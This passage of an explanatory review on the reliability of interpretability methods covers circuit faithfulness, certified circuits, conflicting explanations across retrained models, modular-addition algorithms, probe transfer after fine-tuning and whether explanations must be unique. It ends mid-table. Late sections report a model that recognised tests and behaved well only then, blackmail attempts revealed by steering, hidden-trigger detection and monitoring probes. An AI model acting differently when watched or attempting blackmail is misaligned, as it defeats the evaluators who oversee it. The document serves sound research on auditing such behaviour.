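They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with a tiny $Q$ don't dominate the result. But errors in opposite directions then cancel. For the two prompts above, the average unfaithfulness is 5.05, while the pooled value is 0, because the circuit falls short by 0.05 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.05 on the other. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the total effect gives 0.20, which describes this circuit better than either of those values.

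### What a certified circuit guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove stability rather than measure it. Their method works with any discovery program. It deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs the program on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method certifies that an edge is in the circuit if the program almost certainly selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs, and that it is out if the program almost certainly rejects it that often. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the edge out of the circuit.

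The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose somebody replaces $r$ prompts. A run can notice only if at least one of the $r$ survives the deletion, and all of them disappear with probability $p^r$. The share of runs that select an edge can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. If the share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

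With $p = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.9$, this allows 50 changes, and the guarantee also covers adding or removing prompts. It holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, because 1,000 runs only estimate the true share.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays exactly the same within this limit, but the proof supports a slightly weaker claim. Suppose the program selects an edge in 91 per cent of runs. After 50 changes, the share could fall to just over 51 per cent. Most runs would still select the edge, so the majority decision would be the same. But because the share would be below 90 per cent, the method would abstain and the edge would drop out of the circuit.

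The larger limits also raise a practical problem because they use a deletion probability of 0.99. The language experiments had 100 prompts per task, so a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of runs keep none. If the program selected no edges in those runs, no edge could appear in more than about 63 per cent of all runs, which is too few to certify it as part of the circuit. Either the program returns edges even without any prompts, or it departs from the independent deletion that the proof assumes. The guarantee for the bag sentence used a lower deletion probability, 0.95, which leaves about five prompts per run and allows nine changes.

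The certified circuits for GPT-2 small were 38 to 75 per cent smaller than the best EAP-IG circuits and equally accurate on prompts of the same kind. Even so, they were enormous next to those in the earlier study. These are the sizes reported for IOI in GPT-2 small, although the prompts and tests differ:

| Study | Edges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues, EAP-IG | 20 | Disagrees with the model on 11% of prompts |
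| Wu and colleagues, CEAP on single prompts | 6,000 | Average unfaithfulness still above 0.2 |
| Anani and colleagues, EAP-IG | About 9,700 | Correct on all test prompts |
| Anani and colleagues, certified | About 4,200 | Correct on all test prompts |

The circuit for a task has no definite size until someone specifies the test it has to pass. Twenty edges can be enough to pick the right name, but even thousands don't reproduce how strongly the model prefers that name.

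The method also worked on image networks, but one of its headline results needs careful interpretation. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network classified 7 per cent correctly, ordinary circuits 60 per cent and certified circuits 94 per cent. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification keeps the parts that represent the concept and removes misleading ones. But each circuit was built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. A circuit that is right on pictures the network gets wrong is also a poor explanation of how the network reaches its answers.

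Certification reduced the effect of the random deletions. Across 40 seeds, the certified circuits for 100 image classes had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. This result and the guarantee apply only to one network and one discovery program with fixed settings, so they don't cover a switch from the sum to the median or a circuit in a separately trained network. A program that returned the same 200 edges whatever its prompts were would also be certified.

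Certification also does not establish that a circuit is unique. A network might have two parallel paths, A and B, that work equally well. If the discovery program always selected A, the method would certify A, and the auditor would never learn about B. If the program selected each path in half the runs, the method would abstain on both and return a circuit that contains neither.

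## Retraining the network: whether the explanation carries over

Auditors rarely work with the same network for long. Tsatsos (2026) studied four language models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, and each had at least two successors within months. If the company in the opening example replaces its model, the auditor has to decide whether the list of two hundred connections still applies.

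The EU AI Act requires "identification and traceability" of AI systems, so somebody has to judge when two versions count as the same system. Glukhov (2026), in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, argues that neither behaviour nor internal structure settles this. A finite number of tests can reveal a difference between two networks but can't prove that they behave alike on every input. Comparing weights doesn't settle the question either, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Anyone who calls an update "the same system" therefore has to specify what has stayed the same, such as its training procedure or its behaviour within some tolerance.

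### Two reasons for a changed explanation

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one copy of GPT-2, every difference between the dictionaries came from the explainer, because the network never changed. Retraining the network adds a second possible cause. Let $m(f)$ be the estimand for network $f$, and $\hat m(f)$ the explainer's estimate of it. For two networks,

$$\hat m(f_1) - \hat m(f_2) = \big[m(f_1) - m(f_2)\big] + \big[\hat m(f_1) - m(f_1)\big] - \big[\hat m(f_2) - m(f_2)\big]$$

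The first bracket is a real difference between the networks, and the other two are the explainer's errors. An auditor can estimate the random errors by rerunning the explainer on each network with new seeds and samples. If the circuits from two networks have a Jaccard index of 0.50, but circuits from a single network with resampled prompts have an index of only 0.56, retraining may have changed very little.

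The explanations can conflict even when they contain no error. In the regression with two identical inputs, two runs of gradient descent ended at the weights (1, 1) and (3, −1). These weights are also the models' saliency maps, and both maps are exact. The models agree on all the training data, but raising the second input alone raises the first model's output and lowers the second model's.

### Equally accurate models with conflicting explanations

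In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the Rashomon set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \big\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathrm{loss}(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{loss}(g) + \varepsilon\big\}$$

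Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, worked out when explanations can conflict within such a set for a weighted sum of features. The Shapley value of feature $k$ is then $w_kx_k$ if the features average zero, so it changes sign exactly when the weight does. If the features are independent, the weights in the set cover an interval of width

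$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{v_k + \alpha}}$$

where $v_k$ is the average square of the feature and $\alpha$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and no penalty, a feature with $v_k = 1$ has an interval of width 0.2. If its best weight is 0.05, the set includes weights from −0.05 to 0.15, so some models count the feature against an applicant and others count it in her favour. Correlation between features widens the interval. Two identical features are the extreme case, because without a penalty the interval is infinitely wide.

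They then trained models to predict missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and insurance claims. For each dataset, they tried 408 combinations of model type and settings with three seeds each, and kept the best 36 of the 1,224 models. They also trained the best combination 100 times, changing only the seed. For 1,000 people per dataset, they calculated how often two models from the same group gave conflicting Shapley explanations. They used the same random samples for every model, so identical models would have had identical explanations.

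| Dataset | Top three features differ: best 36 models | Top three differ: new seed only | A top-five feature changes sign: best 36 models | Sign change: new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 79.4% | 51.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% |
| Loans | 59.9% | 35.6% | 29.0% | 10.4% |
| Insurance | 76.6% | 43.4% | 23.6% | 0.6% |

The figures for the top three features overstate how much the explanations differ, because they count a difference even when two nearly tied features swap third and fourth place. A change of sign is more serious. An applicant might learn from one model's explanation that her existing credit lines hurt her application, and from an equally good model's explanation that they helped. When the threshold accepted half of all applicants, two models disagreed about the decision itself in only 4 to 13 per cent of cases.

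It would be convenient if disagreement between the models' predictions warned of conflicting explanations. Brunet and colleagues measured that disagreement by the epistemic uncertainty

$$U(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H\big(f_i(x)\big)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is model $i$'s predicted probability and $H$ is entropy, which is largest at a probability of 0.5. If two models both give an applicant 0.5, $U$ is zero, even if the first model's prediction rises with income and the second's falls. If they give 0.2 and 0.8, $U$ is 0.19, even if income has exactly the same effect in both. Predictions depend on the height of a function at one point, while explanations depend on its shape.

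In the credit card and insurance data, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the agreement of explanations was close to zero, between −0.17 and 0.23. In the loan data it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so high uncertainty gave some warning that the explanations would disagree. A lender can't know beforehand which case applies, so it would have to compare the explanations directly.

None of this makes any single explanation wrong. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation should change when the model does. But an applicant who spends a year closing credit lines on the lender's advice may then find that doing so hurts her application under a new model.

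### Clocks and pizzas

Shapley values describe the effects of inputs, but retraining can also change the procedure inside a network. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied this with modular addition, which is how we add hours when we say that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They trained small transformers to add numbers on a dial with $p = 59$ positions.

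Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, with number $a$ at angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Earlier researchers had found a network that adds the two angles, as a clock hand does. Zhong and colleagues found networks that seemed to average the two points instead. The midpoint of numbers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

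The midpoint's direction depends on the sum and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. On an ordinary 12-hour dial, the pairs (1, 3), (12, 4) and (11, 5) all add up to 4. The first two midpoints lie on the line towards 2, at 0.87 and 0.5 of the radius, and the third is exactly at the centre. So is the midpoint of 1 and 7, which add up to 8, so averaging can't tell these two sums apart. Because each sum corresponds to a line that cuts the disc like a pizza, the researchers called this the Pizza algorithm. For a candidate answer $c$, the two algorithms give the logits

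$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

With only one circle kept at a time in a suspected Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. As the Pizza formula predicts, accuracy fell to zero when the difference between the two numbers put them opposite each other on the circle. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

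Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with a version that treats both numbers alike. Networks tended towards Pizza when they had little ordinary attention and towards Clock when they had more. In wider networks, the shift from Pizza to Clock came at a higher level of ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

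### A description that fits both

These results cast doubt on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar mechanisms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, responded with a more general description that covers both algorithms.

It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder rules out most candidates, and only one number passes both tests. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar but less exact. The neurons of one frequency favour a group of candidate answers, those of another frequency favour a different group, and the correct answer is the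 one they all favour. In a simple model, the logit for answer $c$ with frequencies $k_1, \dots, k_m$ is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k_j(c-a-b)}{p}\Big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, so the total is $m$, while at a wrong answer the cosines tend to cancel. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. For $p = 59$, their bound implies that five frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.5 over every other answer at least 90 per cent of the time. Earlier studies had found three to seven frequencies in similar networks. The number of frequencies in newly trained networks also grew roughly as the logarithm of $p$.

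Several of the same researchers later challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each type from the original study. They grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, over 99 per cent of the variation in the group they examined lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the disc expected of a Pizza. Across 703 newly trained networks of four designs, the two attention designs were almost indistinguishable on the paper's measure.

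One design did differ. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of combining them first, formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions:

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb)$$

Adding the first entry to the third and the second to the fourth turns this torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore suggest that networks learn either one common shape or a linear projection of it.

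Whether two networks "do the same thing" thus depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description | Does it hold across networks? |
|---|---|
| Which neurons and frequencies the network uses | No |
| The first layer forms a disc | For the Clock and Pizza designs, but not for side-by-side inputs |
| Several frequencies each favour a group of answers | For all the designs tested |
| The network adds correctly | For every successful network |

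The description in the last row is perfectly stable but doesn't explain the mechanism. The third row is more informative, since it predicts how the number of frequencies grows with $p$, but its formula with $m$ frequencies leaves out how the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that this dependence was strong in their Pizza network and very weak in their Clock network. Predicting the sums for which a network's output is least confident therefore requires the more detailed description, even though it may not hold after retraining.

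The unified account may also leave out some networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in the original study arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. Other networks arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the arrangements that failed it may have been nearly circular. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circles "a robust empirical regularity" of modular addition studies, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages unless many of the exceptions were minor.

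### Circuits whose parts change during training

Language models show a similar pattern. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on a task.

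Their most detailed results concern the task in the opening example, where the answer is "Anna". Some attention heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, and others use this to direct attention away from Tom. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

The heads that do these jobs change during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. For another task, the main head that predicts the next item in a sequence weakened near the end of training, just as a different head took over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

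To test whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured each step by the share of the total effect that passed through the expected heads:

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could influence this step}}$$

This share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The claim that a particular head copies the name can therefore become false within one training run, even though some heads still copy the name that appears once.

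The test is biased toward the known algorithm. At every checkpoint the researchers selected heads by how well those heads performed the expected roles, so a second mechanism could have developed undetected within the unexplained share. Comparing checkpoints from one run is also a weak test of retraining, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights. Comparing models of different sizes gives stronger evidence, since those models started from separate weights. They used largely the same algorithm, although the smallest model tested lacked one type of head. However, all the models came from the same family and were trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

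### Similar outputs with different representations

A probe or an SAE depends on the activations, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether either will work on a retrained network. Under the conditions described for probes, if two networks output exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their activations in the last hidden layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved an early version of this result in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) and tested how close real networks come to it.

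They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of one network's activations that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of another's. The average correlation is 1 if a linear map connects the two sets of activations. In networks trained to match the halves of small photographs, it rose with more training, more data and larger networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, activations were more similar in the last layer than in three earlier ones, which fits the theory, since the theory covers only the last layer.

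Real networks never have exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal ones are not enough. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

Suppose both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.999. The first gives "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, and the second reverses them. The divergence is only 0.0018 because the probabilities that differ are tiny. But the ratio of "dog" to "truck" is 9 in the first network and 1/9 in the second, so the two networks could have quite different activations for this picture.

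Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks on this principle. They rearranged the clusters of activations for different classes, together with the readout vector for each class. Lengthening the readout vectors then made both networks more confident, so the differences among the unlikely classes mattered less and less to the divergence:

| Length of readout vectors | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
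|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This contradicts neither the result for exactly equal probabilities nor Lee and Kondor's bound for nearly equal networks. That bound depends on the gap between logits, which stays large here.

Training can produce a milder version of the same problem. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. This experiment exaggerates the problem because the networks had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, where each cluster has few possible neighbours, and because their divergence of about 1.1 means their outputs weren't especially close. In simulations, wider networks had more similar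 representations, consistent with the earlier results on size.

They also propose a stricter distance between outputs that takes unlikely classes into account. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the representation has $M$ dimensions, their measure of dissimilarity, where 0 means no difference, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, or about 0.0001 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Even with two dimensions, the image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to be useful.

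### Probes after fine-tuning

Companies usually make a new version by training an existing model further, which changes it less than starting again. Tsatsos tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after this further training, applying a probe trained on a base model unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The probe's training prompts included safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

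In the successor models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. In the reasoning models, the rotation alone would have left 82 to 86 per cent of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts along the probe's direction, but 88 to 98 per cent remained.

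So an auditor can't infer from a changed direction that an old probe has stopped working. She should also check what the probe detects. On the second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and their advantage over a classifier that used only the text shrank to as little as 0.03. Part of what carried over may have been a response to alarming words, which both versions of a model process in the same way.

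A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable alarm either. AUROC measures only how a probe ranks examples, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, even if every harmless request now exceeds the threshold. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports a case in which AUROC barely changed but the predicted scores became too high. Its probes predict how well a language model will perform on benchmarks. One trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.763 at step 800,000. When the researchers added strong noise to the later model's weights, the AUROC was still 0.751, but the model's actual score fell from 0.498 to 0.292 while the predicted score fell only from 0.516 to 0.456.

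A probe used to monitor a model's behaviour might also keep detecting a piece of information after fine-tuning has stopped the model from acting on it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in the representations that a probe reads.

### SAEs and circuits after fine-tuning

SAEs have a more mixed record. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues, who trained SAEs on base models and used them on the corresponding chat models. For Mistral-7B, the base-model SAE preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01 per cent for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. For a small Gemma model, the base-model SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents keep their meanings. In a later comparison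 by Galichin and colleagues, reconstruction was only 7 to 8 per cent worse on chat models, but the latents activated in different patterns. An auditor who reuses the old latent descriptions would need to check them on the new model.

For circuits, Tsatsos cites a study by Prakash and colleagues of how a model tracks which object has which property. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job more strongly. The mechanism for refusal may be less stable. Nguyen and colleagues found that it depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. This matters for audits because developers use post-training to change this kind of behaviour, so evidence from a task whose mechanism fine-tuning preserved is a poor guide to whether a refusal circuit has survived.

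Most of these successes also depend on the models sharing a base model. Tsatsos notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues could use the same direction to detect hidden triggers in several models trained from one base model, but not in models trained from different ones. If the company's new version starts from a different base model, the auditor has no reason to expect the old direction to work, even if the two versions give similar answers.

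## Whether an explanation has to be unique

Even before anyone retrains a network, its probe directions, SAE dictionaries and circuits can have rivals that fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume, usually without saying so, that a behaviour has one correct explanation. They trace the assumption partly to psychology, since people prefer a single coherent story and want a definite answer. That preference doesn't make non-uniqueness a defect. The argument that it is one has three premises:

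1. To explain a network is to say how it works.
2. Incompatible accounts of how it works cannot all be right.
3. Evidence that fits several incompatible accounts equally well supports none of them in particular.

If all three claims hold, a company that submits one of several equally good circuits has not yet explained its network. Pluralists reply that the different explanations are often compatible, and pragmatists reply that an explanation only has to be useful.

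### When several accounts can be true together

Explanatory pluralism is the view that the world is too complex for one comprehensive explanation, and that several explanations can coexist because they answer different questions or leave out different details. For example, one explanation of a network that does modular addition is that several frequencies each favour a group of answers. Another is that the first layer averages two points on a circle. Both can be true of the same network, because the first leaves out detail that the second includes.

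To exclude such cases, Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network, yet name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of it. This definition still covers some pairs that don't contradict each other. If two neurons both carry the value of "A OR B", two people who each locate the value in a different neuron are both right, and they disagree only if each claims to have found the only place.

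Other pairs are a single account in two notations, like two dictionaries that list the same latents in different orders, or a residual stream before and after a rotation. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry. Physics has a less obvious example. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the Lagrangian formulation of mechanics uses position $x$ and velocity $v$, while the Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum $p$:

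$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

The standard rules turn the Lagrangian $L$ into the equation $m\,dv/dt = -kx$, and the Hamiltonian $H$ into the pair $dx/dt = p/m$ and $dp/dt = -kx$. Substituting $p = mv$ shows that the two descriptions are equivalent.

Méloux and colleagues cite these formulations as theories that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Philosophers call it contrastive underdetermination when the evidence fits rival theories equally well. But the pair is more like a rotated basis than like rival circuits, because the rule $p = mv$ converts every state in one formulation into exactly one state in the other, including any state created by pushing the mass.

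Two algorithms for XOR fail this translation test. One computes "A OR B" and "NOT (A AND B)" and joins them with AND. The other computes "A AND NOT B" and "B AND NOT A" and joins them with OR.

| Inputs | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the OR and NOT columns are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't show which input was on. The values in the last two columns do show this, but they are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Therefore, no rule converts either pair of values into the other. If each account claims to list everything that a layer passes on, at most one is right, and a researcher can test them by checking which inputs still produce different values in the layer. A network with spare neurons might carry all four values,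 and then each account is true but incomplete.

### When an explanation only has to work

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a theory only has to be right about what is observable, so scientists can accept it without believing what it says about things nobody can observe. Joshi and colleagues apply this view, called constructive empiricism, to SAEs. They argue that a researcher can use latents to predict and steer a model without claiming that the latents are the model's real concepts.

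Constructive empiricism allows acceptable explanations of a network to differ less than acceptable theories of electrons, because anyone with the model files can read every activation. An explanation that gets an intermediate activation wrong is wrong about something observable. Acceptable explanations can differ mainly in claims that go beyond activations and the effects of interventions, such as "this latent is the model's concept of honesty".

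In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presented a more practical version of this view. It announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and now judged its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal with future ones. Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

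Google DeepMind doesn't dismiss understanding, since one of its suggested proxy tasks is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. A critic in the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. This objection supports letting curiosity guide the choice of research, but someone who accepts it could still be content with several explanations.

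Whether explaining a network means saying how it works depends on one's aim. Méloux and colleagues think that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but that having more than one becomes a problem for anyone who wants to understand the network.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

A dispute about distributed alignment search (DAS) shows how much depends on that aim. DAS looks for a direction in a network's activations that carries a particular variable. It trains a unit vector $v$ so that copying the activation along $v$ from one prompt to another changes the output as expected:

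$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ is the one from the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a direction can pass this test without carrying the variable when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues' smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes from the third. Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in values from a run on 5. Copying the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Copying along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, which also outputs 5. The second patch works because it uses the difference between the two runs in the first unit to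 change the second unit, which is normally zero. They call this an interpretability illusion.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about the bag. Patching along a DAS direction in one MLP reduced the model's lead for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, although replacing the MLP's entire activation didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. DAS also found a more effective direction in an MLP with random weights at the same point in the network. This is strong evidence that the direction's success depended on the MLP's position and hardly at all on what it had learned.

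In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. When they applied the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject that direction too.

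The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output. This part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than a unit vector. Wu and colleagues don't rescale it to length one and write that doing so would make the result worse, but rescaling restores the output to 5. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, because its remaining part points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the genuine one. Either way, the removal test can't identify the illusory direction in this network. The remaining parts point the same way because the network has only one output, whereas GPT-2's MLP has 768. The experiment with random weights doesn't rely on the removal test.

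Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task, so three components with this much influence would together change the prediction.

Makelov and colleagues admit that the "true" explanation is hard to define and that the MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects cancel, although they think the cancellation less likely. In rotated coordinates, the illusory direction of the small network becomes the one that carries the number, so their judgment that this direction is illusory assumes that units, MLPs and attention heads are meaningful parts. Wu and colleagues call the criticism extremely valuable and accept that complex models probably have several fully correct high-level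 accounts. They note that the small network can be described as computing $x - x + x$, which contains two copies of the input.

The two copies are separate variables, because patching both has a different effect from patching either one alone. Patching both gives the activation (3, 2, 5) and an output of 9. Both sides can therefore agree on what each patch does while disagreeing about whether an explanation of how the network works should include a direction whose effect normally cancels out.

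Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states its goal, because a DAS direction can be useful for prediction and control even if it misrepresents the mechanism. Fact editing supports this view. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to one layer's weights can make a model state a different fact by activating a normally inactive pathway, whether or not the layer stored the original fact. They object to concluding from this that the fact was stored there, but not to the edit itself. However, Wu and colleagues question whether directions that misrepresent the mechanism are useful. In the experiments on facts, each direction was fitted to a single pair, and they doubt that it would work for any other.

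### Whether success carries over to new cases

Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection to the pragmatic view in general. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They cite model edits that revert when somebody rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

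In another example, from Google DeepMind's account of the Sonnet 4.5 audit, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but, unlike the successful vector, didn't make it attempt blackmail more often. If the researchers had checked only whether the model mentioned being tested, they could have chosen one of these vectors and concluded that the model was safer than it was.

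A pragmatist can answer that the remedy is more testing. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could pass a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and recommends trying methods on different data. Its researchers expected probes built from a few SAE latents to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but in tests they mostly didn't. Joshi and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to a lack of identification, because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over. They may be right, but testing was enough to discover the failure.

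Uniqueness also does not guarantee that an explanation will hold in new cases. Suppose a network computes $2x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 5)$, and an analyst tests it only on inputs from 0 to 5. If she considers only straight lines, exactly one fits, with a slope of 2. At $x = 8$, that line gives 16, but the network outputs 19. Her explanation was unique only because she assumed the function was a straight line. If she also considers lines with a bend, many fit her tests equally well, because the bend could be anywhere from 5 upward.

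Joshi and colleagues treat whether a result transfers to new settings as a separate question, which they call transportability. They claim a smaller benefit for identifiability, which is that the analyst knows which assumption to check and what failure to expect. In this example, she would know to test inputs above 5.

An explanation can also be safe to use without being unique. In the regression with duplicated inputs, any weights that fit the data are safe to use as long as the inputs remain equal.

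### Reporting what the candidates share

The premise about evidence is right that a tie gives no reason to prefer one account. An analyst might break the tie with a preference for simplicity, but then she has to defend that preference. The premise leaves out that the evidence still supports whatever the tied accounts have in common. Joshi and colleagues, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, regard underdetermination as a normal feature of inference from limited evidence. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the equivalence class and $q(e)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives to some question, the analyst can report the answer when

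$$q(e) = q(e') \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{C}$$

For the duplicated inputs, she can report that the weights add up to 2.

Listing only the parts that all candidate explanations share would be too crude. In the network with two equal parallel paths, A and B, the two smallest circuits have no path in common, but full knowledge of the network still shows that the output survives as long as either path is intact. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour therefore has to remove both paths, whereas either circuit alone would have led her to remove only one.

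How much the candidates need to share depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest these minimum requirements:

| Use | What the candidates must share | Differences that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
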